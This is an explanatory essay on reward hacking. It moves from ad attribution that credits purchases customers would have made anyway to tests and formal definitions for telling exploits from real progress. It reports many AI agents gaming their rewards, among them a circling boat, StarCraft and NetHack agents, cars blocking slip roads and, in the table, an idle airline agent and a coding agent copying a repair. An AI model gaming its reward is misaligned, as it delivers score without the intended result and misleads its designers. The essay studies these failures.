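Customers often see an advert for something they had already decided to buy. The advertising system may then get credit for the sale, much as an airline agent that did nothing passed tasks where the database was already correct.

Companies usually judge adverts by attribution, a rule that links each purchase to something the customer saw or clicked beforehand. eBay, for example, credited its Google search adverts with everything a customer bought within 24 hours of clicking one. Attributed purchases can serve as the reward for a learned policy that decides who sees an advert or how much to bid for the space. The policy has no influence over who already wants the product, but its choice of who sees the advert determines which purchases count towards its reward.

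Suppose a shop has two groups of 1,000 customers and can afford 1,000 adverts at 10p each. In group A, 10 per cent of customers would buy without seeing an advert and 10.5 per cent would buy if they saw one. In group B, the figures are 1 and 3 per cent. Each purchase brings the shop £10 in profit.

| | All adverts to A | All adverts to B |
|---|---|---|
| Attributed purchases | 105 | 30 |
| Purchases the adverts added | 5 | 20 |
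| Total purchases in both groups | 115 | 130 |
| Cost per attributed purchase | £0.95 | £3.33 |
| Cost per added purchase | £20 | £5 |

A policy trained on attributed purchases chooses A, although the adverts add four times as many purchases in B. The policy also loses money, because £100 of adverts brings in £50 of extra profit.

A policy trained on total purchases would choose B. The 110 purchases that customers make without adverts would then count whatever the policy did, just as rain counted whatever the robot did when every tray in the greenhouse had a sensor. Attribution is like the sensor on the robot's arm, because it counts those purchases only if the policy has shown the buyer an advert.

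### Measuring what an advert adds

The incremental effect of an advert is the difference it makes to the probability of a purchase:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | x] = p₁(x) − p₀(x)

Here x describes the customer. Y(1) is 1 if the customer would buy after seeing the advert and 0 otherwise, and Y(0) is 1 if the same customer would buy without seeing it and 0 otherwise. Their averages, p₁ and p₀, are the purchase probabilities with and without the advert, so p₀ is the no-action baseline. The advert raises the purchase probability by 0.5 percentage points in group A and 2 points in group B.

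Nobody can observe what the same customer would do both with and without the advert at the same time. Comparing people who saw the advert with people who did not is misleading if the policy chose who saw it. If it showed the advert to 900 people in A and 100 in B, 9.75 per cent of the viewers would buy, compared with 1.9 per cent of everyone else. The advert would seem to add 7.85 percentage points, about 12 times its true average effect on those viewers of 0.65 points.

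A randomised hold-out group solves this problem. The company picks some eligible customers at random and shows them no advert. Because the choice is random, the two groups differ on average only in whether they were shown the advert, so the difference between their purchase rates estimates τ.

*Incrementality Bidding and Attribution* (2022) uses the effect to limit bids, so that an advertiser never pays more for an advert than the advert adds to gross profit. In the example, an advert is worth 0.005 · £10 = 5p in group A and 20p in group B, so at a price of 10p the shop should advertise only to B.

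### The eBay experiments

eBay ran large experiments of this kind in 2012. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2014), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, describe them in a working paper that the journal *Econometrica* published in 2015.

In the first experiment, eBay stopped advertising at Microsoft and Yahoo on searches that included the word "eBay", but continued at Google. Clicks from Microsoft's search engine fell by 5.6 per cent, but Blake and colleagues estimated a loss of only 0.5 per cent after using the other search engines to correct for seasonal changes. Most people had clicked the free link to eBay in the ordinary search results instead. In a later test, eBay switched off such adverts in a random half of Germany's 16 states and found no measurable effect on sales.

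The main experiment covered more general searches, such as "cell phone", where customers might not have had eBay in mind. For 60 days, eBay stopped advertising on these searches in 68 of the 210 market regions in the United States. The researchers drew candidate regions at random, then used an algorithm to select test and control regions whose past sales had moved together.

In the test regions, attributed sales fell by more than 72 per cent. Total sales hardly changed. Blake and colleagues estimated that the adverts raised them by 0.66 per cent, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. They converted this effect, β, into a return on investment using public figures for eBay's annual US revenue R ($2,881 million) and search advertising S ($51 million):

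return = β / (1 + β) · R / S − 1 ≈ 0.0066 / 1.0066 · 2,881 / 51 − 1 ≈ −63%

| Method | Estimated return |
|---|---|
| Regression of sales on advertising spending | 4,173% |
| The same regression, allowing for region and date | 1,632% |
| Experiment | −63% |

The regressions gave such high returns because eBay paid for each click. People who intend to buy something search and click more, so spending rises along with sales even if the adverts have no effect. The experimental estimate is much lower but imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval from −124 to −3 per cent. On these figures, the adverts would have needed to raise sales by about 1.8 per cent to pay for themselves.

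eBay's customers included equivalents of both groups in the example. The adverts brought in new users and increased purchases by people who had bought only one or two items in the previous year. They had no significant effect on more frequent buyers, who accounted for most of the attributed sales.

Counting incremental clicks would not have been a good substitute for counting incremental sales. More than half of the paid clicks that eBay lost in the main experiment did not return through free search results, so the adverts were bringing in extra clicks, but not a comparable number of extra sales.

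The estimates cover only short-term sales, and a new customer may keep buying for years. Blake and colleagues expect any long-term benefit to be small because most of the ad spending went toward reaching customers who already knew eBay well. They think their results probably apply to other famous brands but perhaps not to small or new companies.

The eBay experiments tested the adverts as a whole, not a policy trained on attributed sales. Algorithms updated eBay's bids every day and sent them to the search engines automatically. In *Inside eBay's business intelligence* (Tullett, 2012), eBay architect Tom Fastner said the company tracked 170 million keywords and calculated what to bid to reach the top five positions. Neither account describes bids learned from a reward. The eBay results are therefore strong evidence that attributed sales can be a bad reward, but they do not show what a policy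 trained on that reward would learn.

### Recommenders trained on the difference

*Uplift-based Evaluation and Optimization of Recommenders* (Sato, Singh and colleagues, 2019) describes a customer who buys every item on a list of recommendations. The list is 100 per cent accurate, but it adds no sales if the customer would have bought the same items anyway. A list that is only 50 per cent accurate adds more sales if the customer would not have bought some of those items without the recommendation.

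Ordinary recommenders learn from records in which every purchased item is a positive example. Sato and colleagues changed the labels.

| | Bought | Not bought |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended | Positive | Negative |
| Not recommended | Negative | Sometimes positive |

An item that someone bought without a recommendation did not need one, so it becomes a negative example. An item that was neither recommended nor bought might have sold with a recommendation. To see why these labels work, suppose that the shop recommends an item to a random half of its customers and that the bottom-right cell is always positive. Then

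P(positive) = ½ · p₁ + ½ · (1 − p₀) = ½ + ½ · (p₁ − p₀)

A model that learns this probability ranks items by their incremental effect. In real records, the bottom-right cell contains nearly every item in the shop, and most of them would not sell even if recommended. Sato and colleagues therefore counted items in this cell as positive only with probability α, which they tuned for each dataset.

*Optimization and Explanation of Recommenders to Increase the Causal Effect of Recommendations* (Sato, 2020), a doctoral thesis that includes this work, compares models on records from two grocery retailers and a job site. Both models in the next table use matrix factorisation, which represents each user and item as a list of numbers and predicts a match from them. Uplift is the estimated increase in purchase probability, in percentage points, for a model's top 10 items. Precision is the percentage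 of its top 30 items that customers bought. On the job site, clicking on or applying for a job counts as a purchase.

| Data | Uplift, ordinary labels | Uplift, new labels | Precision, ordinary labels | Precision, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dunnhumby (groceries) | 6.44 | 24.77 | 15.98 | 4.00 |
| Tafeng (groceries) | 7.32 | 11.45 | 5.65 | 1.29 |
| Xing (jobs) | 10.37 | 12.27 | 1.89 | 1.04 |

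Uplift rose and precision fell on all three datasets, so judging the models by precision would have meant choosing the worse one each time. On the Dunnhumby data, the ordinary model tended to recommend popular items, while the new one tended to recommend impulse purchases such as pasta sauce and ready meals.

These estimates come from old records, not a randomised experiment. The grocery data also contained no personalised recommendations. Sato counted an item as recommended if it appeared in Dunnhumby's weekly mailer or if Tafeng had discounted it by more than 10 per cent. Some of the uplift may therefore be a response to lower prices.

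Sato also calculated the uplift with a correction for the shop's tendency to recommend some items more than others. The correction weights each record by one divided by the probability of what happened, so an item with a 1 per cent chance of being recommended gets a weight of 100 when it is. A few such records can dominate an estimate and make it unstable, so Sato rescaled the weights to limit this. With the correction, the Dunnhumby uplift was 17.26 points for the new labels and 3.93 for the ordinary ones.

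### The cost in noise

Even a perfectly randomised hold-out group gives a noisier signal than attribution does. In the example with two groups, attributed purchase rates differ by 7.5 points. With about 84 viewers from each group, that gap equals 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance. The incremental effects differ by only 1.5 points, and each effect is a difference between two noisy rates. Reaching the same threshold takes about 3,800 people with the advert and 3,800 without it in each group. That is about 15,200 people in total, roughly 90 times the 168 with which attribution reaches the wrong answer.

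Bidding is harder still because a customer may see several adverts before buying. *Incrementality Bidding via Reinforcement Learning under Mixed and Delayed Reward* (Badanidiyuru, Feng and colleagues, 2022) studies an advertiser that does not know in advance how much each advert adds to purchases and has to learn this while bidding. The purchases arrive late and mix the effects of different adverts. Over T episodes of H rounds, the total shortfall of the paper's algorithm from the best bidding policy grows no faster than H²√T, apart from logarithmic factors. The bound on the average shortfall per episode therefore shrinks like 1/√T, so halving it takes about four times as many episodes.

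### Trials at LinkedIn and Spotify

Wei, Bencina and colleagues (2026), in *From Prediction to Incrementality*, replaced a LinkedIn marketing system that targeted members by their predicted response. The new system estimates each member's response with and without marketing, tries some choices with uncertain effects to improve its estimates, and allocates adverts within a budget. It can also send nothing. In an eight-week randomised trial, it raised LinkedIn's measure of long-term value by 7.20 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.31 to 14.09 per cent.

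The interval is wide even for a trial of this size, and the new system differed from the old one in several ways. An offline simulation better isolated the effect of changing the target. With the same allocation method, using incremental effects instead of predicted responses raised the average net return from $0.39 to $0.46, but the margins of error were $0.18 and $0.13, respectively. Both the trial and the simulation showed an improvement, but they don't establish how much of LinkedIn's gain came from the change of target.

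At Spotify, Vlontzos, O'Riordan and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models*, used a hold-out group that the company already had. They could not simply subtract one rate from the other. Spotify credits a recommendation with a stream only within minutes or hours, but it counts streams in the hold-out group over two days, because people take longer to find music on their own. The researchers therefore kept two separate predictions and recommended an item only if

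p̂₁(x) ≥ θ₁ and p̂₀(x) ≤ θ₀

where θ₁ and θ₀ are thresholds. The first condition selects people who are likely to listen after a recommendation, and the second excludes those who are likely to listen without one. In a trial with millions of users, adding the second condition reduced the number of recommendations shown by 7.1 per cent. Listening to recommended content changed by −0.37 per cent, with an interval from −0.86 to +0.21 per cent.

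A hold-out group can also mislead if adverts affect the people or products in it. Suppose a travel site promotes one of two similar hotels, each with 50 bookings. Bookings at the promoted hotel rise to 60, but 8 of the extra 10 come from the other hotel, which falls to 42. Comparing the hotels suggests a gain of 18 bookings, when the site has gained only 2. *Direct Profit Estimation Using Uplift Modeling under Clustered Network Interference* (van den Akker, 2025) trains a promotion policy with an estimator that allows for such effects. In simulations, the policy did significantly better than methods that ignore these effects, especially when the effects were large. Simulations cannot show how strong the effects are on a real site.

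### When attributed purchases are good enough

Because incremental effects are so hard to measure, a company might reasonably choose to measure attributed purchases instead. They are plentiful and can be counted quickly, and sometimes they lead to the same decisions as incremental effects would.

When hardly anyone would act without an advert, the probability of acting without it (p₀) is close to zero. The probability of acting with it (p₁) is then almost the same as the advert's effect (p₁ − p₀). Sato gives clicks on adverts as an example, since nobody can click an advert that isn't there, although eBay's experience shows that clicks may be the wrong thing to count. A better example is a new company that few people have heard of and that does not yet rank high in search results.

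Vlontzos and colleagues think Spotify's home page is close to this case. They infer from their trial that about 93 per cent of the existing recommendations were already incremental, because listeners had few other ways to discover the content. The evidence does not fully support this. The researchers chose the thresholds partly to meet a target for reducing recommendations, so the 7 per cent they removed need not include every unnecessary one. They also measured the 7 per cent against a version of the new model that applied only the first condition but had still learned from the hold-out group, so it does not directly measure how many of the existing recommender's recommendations were unnecessary.

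Attribution also ranks customers correctly if they are all equally likely to buy without an advert, even if that likelihood is high. For example, if 10 per cent of each of two groups would buy without an advert, and 10.5 per cent of the first and 12 per cent of the second would buy with one, attributed purchases would correctly favour the second group. They would still overstate the profit from advertising to either group, so advertisers could use them to choose customers but not to set the budget.

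A company can correct the overstatement by running an occasional hold-out test and multiplying attributed purchases by the share that the adverts caused. This works only if the share is similar for everyone the policy can choose between. In the original example, the share is 5 out of 105 in group A and 20 out of 30 in group B. If the shop advertised to both groups and measured one overall share, it would get 25 out of 135, or 18.5 per cent. Multiplying each group's attributed purchases by this share would give 19.4 added purchases for A and 5.6 for B, and the policy would still choose A.

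## How to tell exploitation from genuine progress

An advertising policy that targets people who were about to buy anyway earns its reward from decisions it did not influence. A policy that holds a balloon in position by letting it drift on the right wind also relies on something it does not influence, but it does what the balloon's owners want. A useful test has to distinguish between the two.

### Balloons and gliders

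Loon flew internet balloons in the stratosphere until 2021. Its chief technology officer explained in *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Candido, 2020) that a pilot can only move such a balloon up or down. The wind carries it sideways, in a direction that varies with height. Bellemare, Candido and colleagues trained a controller to choose the height in *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning* (2020). A reader's summary, *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric looney tunes using RL* (tkukurin, 2020), gives the reward as 1 whenever the balloon is within 50 km of its station.

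In July 2019, Loon flew two balloons over Peru, only one of which used the learned controller. That balloon stayed closer to its target and used less power, according to Freethink's *AI navigation system teaches itself to steer internet balloons*. Tests over the Pacific followed. *Seasonal Station-Keeping of Short Duration High Altitude Balloons using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that on flights lasting days or weeks, Loon's learned controller kept balloons within 50 km of their target about 55 per cent of the time. It also notes that success can vary greatly with season and region. No controller can bring a balloon back if the wind blows away from the station at every height the balloon can reach.

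Gliders have no engine and gain height in thermals, which are rising plumes of warm air that form, break up and drift away within minutes. In *Glider soaring via reinforcement learning in the field*, Reddy, Wong-Ng and colleagues trained a real glider to find and use thermals. After a few days of training (ICTP, *Science Soaring*), it climbed as high as 700 metres (UC San Diego, *Physicists train robotic gliders to soar like birds*).

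A simulated glider in *Co-Design of Aeroelastic Systems with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) had to reach as many waypoints as possible in a limited time. It explored the air nearby and avoided sinking air instead of flying straight to the next waypoint. This detour could help with the task because a glider can trade extra height for speed and so reach more waypoints. The CoastRunners boat made a similar detour, but it never returned to the race.

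### Four tests

The earlier cases suggest four tests.

- **Baseline test:** the policy earns more proxy reward than it would by doing nothing.
- **Dependence test:** the policy keeps its score after someone redraws the event at random or removes it.
- **State test:** the world itself, and not just the measurement, ends up as the designers wanted.
- **Ranking test:** the reward and the designers agree on how the policy compares with alternatives that training could have produced.

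*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) experiments with a small simulated garden that shows why the state test is necessary. A robot is supposed to water tomatoes, but it also gets proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. Checking the plants, rather than the reward, would expose the mistake.

The table applies the tests to the main cases. Some entries are inferences, since nobody reports switching off the PCs near the evolved radio or stopping the boat's targets from coming back.

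| Case | Baseline | Dependence | State | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon choosing winds | Pass | Usually passes with new winds, fails without a helpful one | Pass about 55% of the time | Pass |
| Glider using thermals | Pass | Passes with new thermals, fails without any | Pass | Pass |
| Greenhouse robot under the leak | Pass | Passes with new weather, fails with a sound roof | Fail | Fail |
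| CoastRunners boat | Pass | Fails if targets do not return | Fail | Fail |
| StarCraft team farming shields | Pass | Fails if shields do not recharge | Fails when it stops winning | Fail |
| NetHack agents camping | Pass | Passes with new monsters, fails without any | Fail | Mixed |
| Pokémon agent watching flowers | Depends on where the idle agent stands | Passes with new animations, fails without any | Fail | Fail |
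| NetHack agent hallucinating the Oracle | Pass | Passes with new draws, fails when sober | Fail | Fail |
| Evolved radio | Pass | Fails without the PCs | Fail | Fail |
| StarCraft team handing over its units | Pass | Fails without the built-in AI | Pass | Fail |
| The Brute on Atari games | Pass | Fails with sticky actions | Pass in the unchanging game | Fail |
| Policy copying winning bets | Fail | Fails with new draws | Fail | Pass |
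| Language model trained on coin tosses | Fail | Passes with new tosses | Mixed | Tie |
| Idle airline agent | Fail | Fails if the database needs a change | Pass | Fail |
| Coding agent copying a repair | Pass | Often fails without the repair | Pass | Depends on the purpose |
| Adverts for people already buying | Pass | Passes with new customers, fails without ready buyers | Pass | Fail |

Most of the exploits pass the baseline test because the agent has to act to get into position. The boat earned every point by hitting something, but it fails the ranking test because circling scores higher than finishing, while the designers would rank finishing higher. For the Pokémon agent, the baseline depends on the starting point, because an idle agent sees nothing new indoors but sees as much beside the water as the trained agent does.

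In the dependence test, a reliable exploit still works when the outside events are redrawn, and removing those events also flags help that the task allows. The balloon and the greenhouse robot therefore get the same pair of results. The choice of what to remove also matters. A balloon already near its station would stay there with no wind at all, so the informative test is to remove only the winds that could bring it back.

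Several policies pass the state test but fail the ranking test because their results, though real, did not show what the designers cared about. The game's own program won the StarCraft battles, the Brute's score came from a sequence that worked only in an unchanging game, and the airline's database was correct from the start. Customers who saw the adverts did buy, but the adverts increased purchases only slightly. For copied repairs, the ranking depends on whether the purpose is to fix the bug or to measure skill.

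The policy that copies winning bets shows the opposite pattern, because the reward and the designers both rank it low. Coin tosses give every language model policy the same average reward, so there is no ranking to check. The model's state result is mixed because it answered more of the familiar questions correctly but did not become reliably better at new arithmetic. NetHack's score gets the largest comparison right by ranking winning the game far above camping, but it may rank camping above an attempt to go deeper that ends in an early death.

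### When a proxy can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned the ranking test into a formal definition. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of policy π under two reward functions. The two functions are hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

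In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot follows a fixed plan. Leaving out the kitchen changes a plan's score by at most 1 point, which is never enough to reverse a difference the proxy detects.

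This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, and another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90 per cent of the time. The proxy gives the first policy 1 point and the second 0.9, while the owner values them at 1 and 1.9.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. Over the set of all policies, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or if one of them gives every policy the same return. The argument is simplest when a policy may toss a weighted coin at the start of an episode and stick to the result:

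1. Suppose two rewards never rank any pair of policies in opposite ways, and neither gives every policy the same return. Then some policy is best under both, and another is worst under both.
2. Mix these two, following the best with probability λ. Both returns rise in a straight line as λ increases.
3. Any other policy earns the same as some mixture α under the first reward and the same as some mixture β under the second.
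4. If α and β differed, the mixture halfway between them would beat that policy under one reward and lose to it under the other. So α must equal β for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

Skalse and colleagues also proved the result for policies that look only at the current state. For a finite set of policies, such as all deterministic ones, a useful unhackable proxy always exists if at least two of the policies behave differently.

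Reward from an uncontrolled event usually changes how policies rank if it depends on where the agent is, even when the best policy stays the same. If the event adds the same amount to every policy's return, like the exogenous part in Dietterich and colleagues' decomposition, it cannot change the ranking. Suppose the greenhouse leak brings only 6 litres on rainy days, so that parking earns an average of 3 points a day and the round earns 4. Doing the round every day is then the best policy. But a robot that does its round on 70 per cent of days and otherwise rests at its charging point averages 2.8 points a day, less than the parked robot, although it carries an average of 2.8 litres a day to the trays and the parked robot carries none.

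Looking only at nearly optimal policies does not help. A robot that parks on 2 days in 100 earns more points than one that rests on 1 day in 100 (3.98 against 3.96) but carries fewer litres (3.92 against 3.96).

The balloon's reward is almost certainly hackable too. As tkukurin describes it, the reward is the same at 1 km from the station as at 49 km, and people using the internet service might care about the difference. So hackability does not distinguish the balloon from the boat. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". A hackable proxy could mislead training, but someone still has to check whether the proxy misranks the policy that training found.

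### Proxies that work until training

Laidlaw and colleagues consider this definition too strict to describe the proxies people use. They argue that designers imagine some ordinary behaviour and choose a reward that works for it. Their alternative definition therefore starts from a base policy that represents this behaviour. A reward counts as a proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that the base policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

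In one traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars help to regulate traffic, and average speed is the proxy for short journeys. When people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. But cars trained on speed alone blocked the slip roads, which let traffic on the motorway move freely while the cars behind the blockage never arrived.

Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in five simulated tasks. The figures are median true rewards over five training runs, and higher is better.

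| Task | Base policy | Trained on the proxy alone | With their penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,150 | −930 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin doses | −72,600 | −599,000 | −47,600 | −43,400 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not tested |
| Tomato garden | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The penalty keeps the trained policy close to the base policy. It compares their occupancy measures, which give the share of time, with later steps counting for less, that a policy spends in each state taking each action. If μ is the occupancy measure of the trained policy and μ₀ that of the base policy, the distance between them is

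χ² = E[μ/μ₀ − 1]

where the average is over the states and actions that the trained policy encounters. Writing P for the proxy, R for the true reward and σ for their standard deviations under the base policy, Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

(J_R(π) − J_R(base)) / σ_R ≥ (1/r) · [ (J_P(π) − J_P(base)) / σ_P − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ]

A policy can therefore improve the proxy safely if doing so does not move it too far from the base policy. The bound gives the training objective J_P(π) − λ√χ², where λ = σ_P√(1 − r²).

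The original greenhouse leak, where parking earns 5 points a day, shows how this limits exposure. Suppose that under the base policy, robots do their round on 80 per cent of days, rest at the charging point on 19 per cent and end up in the corner on 1 per cent. Points then correlate at 0.91 with litres carried, so they count as a good proxy. A robot that always parks carries nothing, compared with 3.2 litres for the base policy, so it is reward hacking.

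| Policy | Points per day | χ² | Points minus penalty (λ = 0.698) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always do the round | 4 | 0.25 | 3.65 |
| Always park | 5 | 99 | −1.95 |

The penalty on parking is large because the robot would be in the corner 100 times as often as usual. A more common penalty compares only the probabilities of actions in each state. Small changes in those probabilities can add up over many steps and lead a policy to very different states, as Laidlaw and colleagues saw with insulin doses. Their proof does not guarantee an improvement in every environment, and a penalty on unfamiliar behaviour could also keep a balloon from using a better wind it had found.

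The definition depends heavily on the base policy. If the base policy had robots do their round on 90 per cent of days and park on the other 10 per cent, the correlation would be −0.19 and the points would not count as a proxy. The choice of true reward also matters, as the advertising policy that chose group A shows. Compared with showing no adverts, that policy added five purchases but lost £50, so it is hacking if the true reward is profit but not if it is extra purchases. Compared with splitting the adverts evenly between the groups, it is hacking by either measure.

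*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a related threshold, the value people would get if they deployed no agent. Unlike the baseline test, which uses the proxy reward, this threshold measures what the designers want. A policy can clearly be reward hacking without doing any harm. For example, a simulated boat going in circles is hardly worse than no boat.

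### Controlling an event and responding to it

Causal influence diagrams instead show what a reward gives an agent reason to influence. A diagram has a node for each variable, including the agent's decision and its reward. Arrows show which variables directly affect which others, and an arrow from a variable to the decision means that the agent observes that variable. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) used these diagrams to define two incentives for an agent that makes a single decision.

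The agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if it can gain or lose reward by influencing that variable. Formally, let U be the reward under an optimal policy, and let U_X be the reward if a different decision changed only the variable X and whatever depends on X. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy, some decision makes the expected value of U_X different from that of U. In a causal diagram, this is possible only if arrows lead from the decision through X to the reward.

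A response incentive exists if, under every optimal policy, some change in the variable would change the decision. This requires the diagram to have a path from the variable to the decision once observations that cannot help the agent are removed.

The greenhouse robot cannot have a control incentive over the rain, or over any other strictly exogenous event, because no path leads from its decision to the event. The robot does have a control incentive over its own position, which determines its exposure. Whether it has a response incentive to the rain depends on what it can see and where the sensors are.

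| Sensor position | Can the robot see the sky? | Best policy | Response incentive to rain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the arm | Yes | Park when it rains, do the round when it is dry | Yes |
| On the arm | No | Always park | No |
| In every tray | Yes | Always do the round | No |

A robot that parks every day therefore exploits the rain without having either incentive towards it. The balloon has a response incentive to the wind, as the robot that watches the sky does to the rain. Everitt and colleagues point out that a response incentive can be good or bad. An AI system should respond to its shutdown button, but a system that predicts students' grades may end up responding to race because it uses the school each student attended.

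The robot would also get more reward if it could make it rain. Everitt and colleagues call this "value of control" and distinguish it from a "control incentive". *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) limits incentives to things the agent can influence because incentives should predict behaviour.

The diagrams are more informative when they include the intended goal. A balloon's reward depends on its distance from its station, which is what its owners care about, so the balloon has a control incentive over the intended goal. In the greenhouse, the reward depends on water running past the sensor, not on the seedlings' health. The robot therefore has no control incentive over their health, even though its round happens to keep them alive.

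A path from the goal to the reward is not enough to prevent an exploit. In the invented boat race, finishing earned 200 points, but circling the lagoon still earned more. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams cannot show which of two incentives is stronger.

Their suggested repair for a recommender system has a similar limit. To stop the system from manipulating users' opinions to get more clicks, they would reward it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from each user's original preferences. This removes the incentive to control opinions. It would not fix an advertising policy that seeks out people already prepared to buy, because that policy doesn't need to change anyone's mind.

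### Goals that nobody wrote down

The state and ranking tests both compare a policy with what the designers wanted, but designers rarely write this down in full. In the talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw (2025) described the true reward as something "you can't really write down". If designers instead decide after training what they wanted, they can call any behaviour they dislike a hack.

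Surprise is a poor guide to whether an agent is exploiting its reward. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that broke the conventions of the game. Dharna and colleagues quote David Silver, one of its developers, recalling that some players thought the operator had made a mistake. The move was not reward hacking, because it helped AlphaGo win the game and winning was the whole goal.

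People can often compare two behaviours without being able to define their goal completely. Marklund and colleagues similarly assume that designers are uncertain how to specify their own preferences but could in principle work them out with enough time. OpenAI, for example, had put CoastRunners in a racing benchmark before it saw the boat go in circles, so it did not invent the preference for racing afterwards.

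The objection is stronger where people want different things. Bird and Layzell valued the evolved radio as a new kind of sensor, and the NetHack competition's organisers described staying on the top levels as an intentional strategy. The ranking test then gives a different answer for each purpose, so anyone giving a verdict has to state the purpose too.

Designers can reduce the risk of hindsight by recording some comparisons before training. They might write that finishing slowly is better than scoring high without finishing, or that meeting the Oracle is better than appearing to meet it. They can make the second comparison without foreseeing the yellow mold.

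The other tests depend less on the goal. Anyone can measure how much reward an idle agent gets or repeat a test with new random events. The result of removing an event is harder to interpret, because someone must first decide whether the policy was allowed to rely on that event.

### Flawed rewards and loose environments

Once the designers agree that a policy is an exploit, they have to decide what to change. Dharna and colleagues divide reward hacking into two overlapping groups. In one, the reward is flawed, and designers usually change what they reward. In the other, the reward may be sound, but the environment lets the agent avoid the task, and designers usually add a rule or fix a bug.

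Dharna and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between exploiting the environment and exploiting the reward is fuzzy. They class the StarCraft team that handed over its units as exploiting the environment because the researchers changed the boundary logic. If the researchers had penalised the handover instead, they would have classed the same behaviour as exploiting the reward.

A hide-and-seek game from OpenAI is hard to place in either group. The hiders had a head start and an endless playing area, so they learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it forever. The researchers enclosed the area and added a penalty for leaving it.

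The distinction is therefore mainly useful for choosing a repair, and either kind may work. The greenhouse owner could change the environment by mending the roof, or change the reward by putting a sensor in every tray. Either repair would make the round worth more than parking. The sensors would still work if a new leak opened over another tray, but the roof would have to be mended again.

The environment also determines which events are outside the agent's control. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that learned to play the shooting game Doom inside a neural network trained to imitate it. In the real game, monsters throw fireballs and the player has to dodge them. In the imitation, the agent found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from firing and even put out fireballs as they formed. The reward for surviving was reasonable, but the agent could control events in the imitation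 that it could only respond to in the real game, so such a policy fails there.
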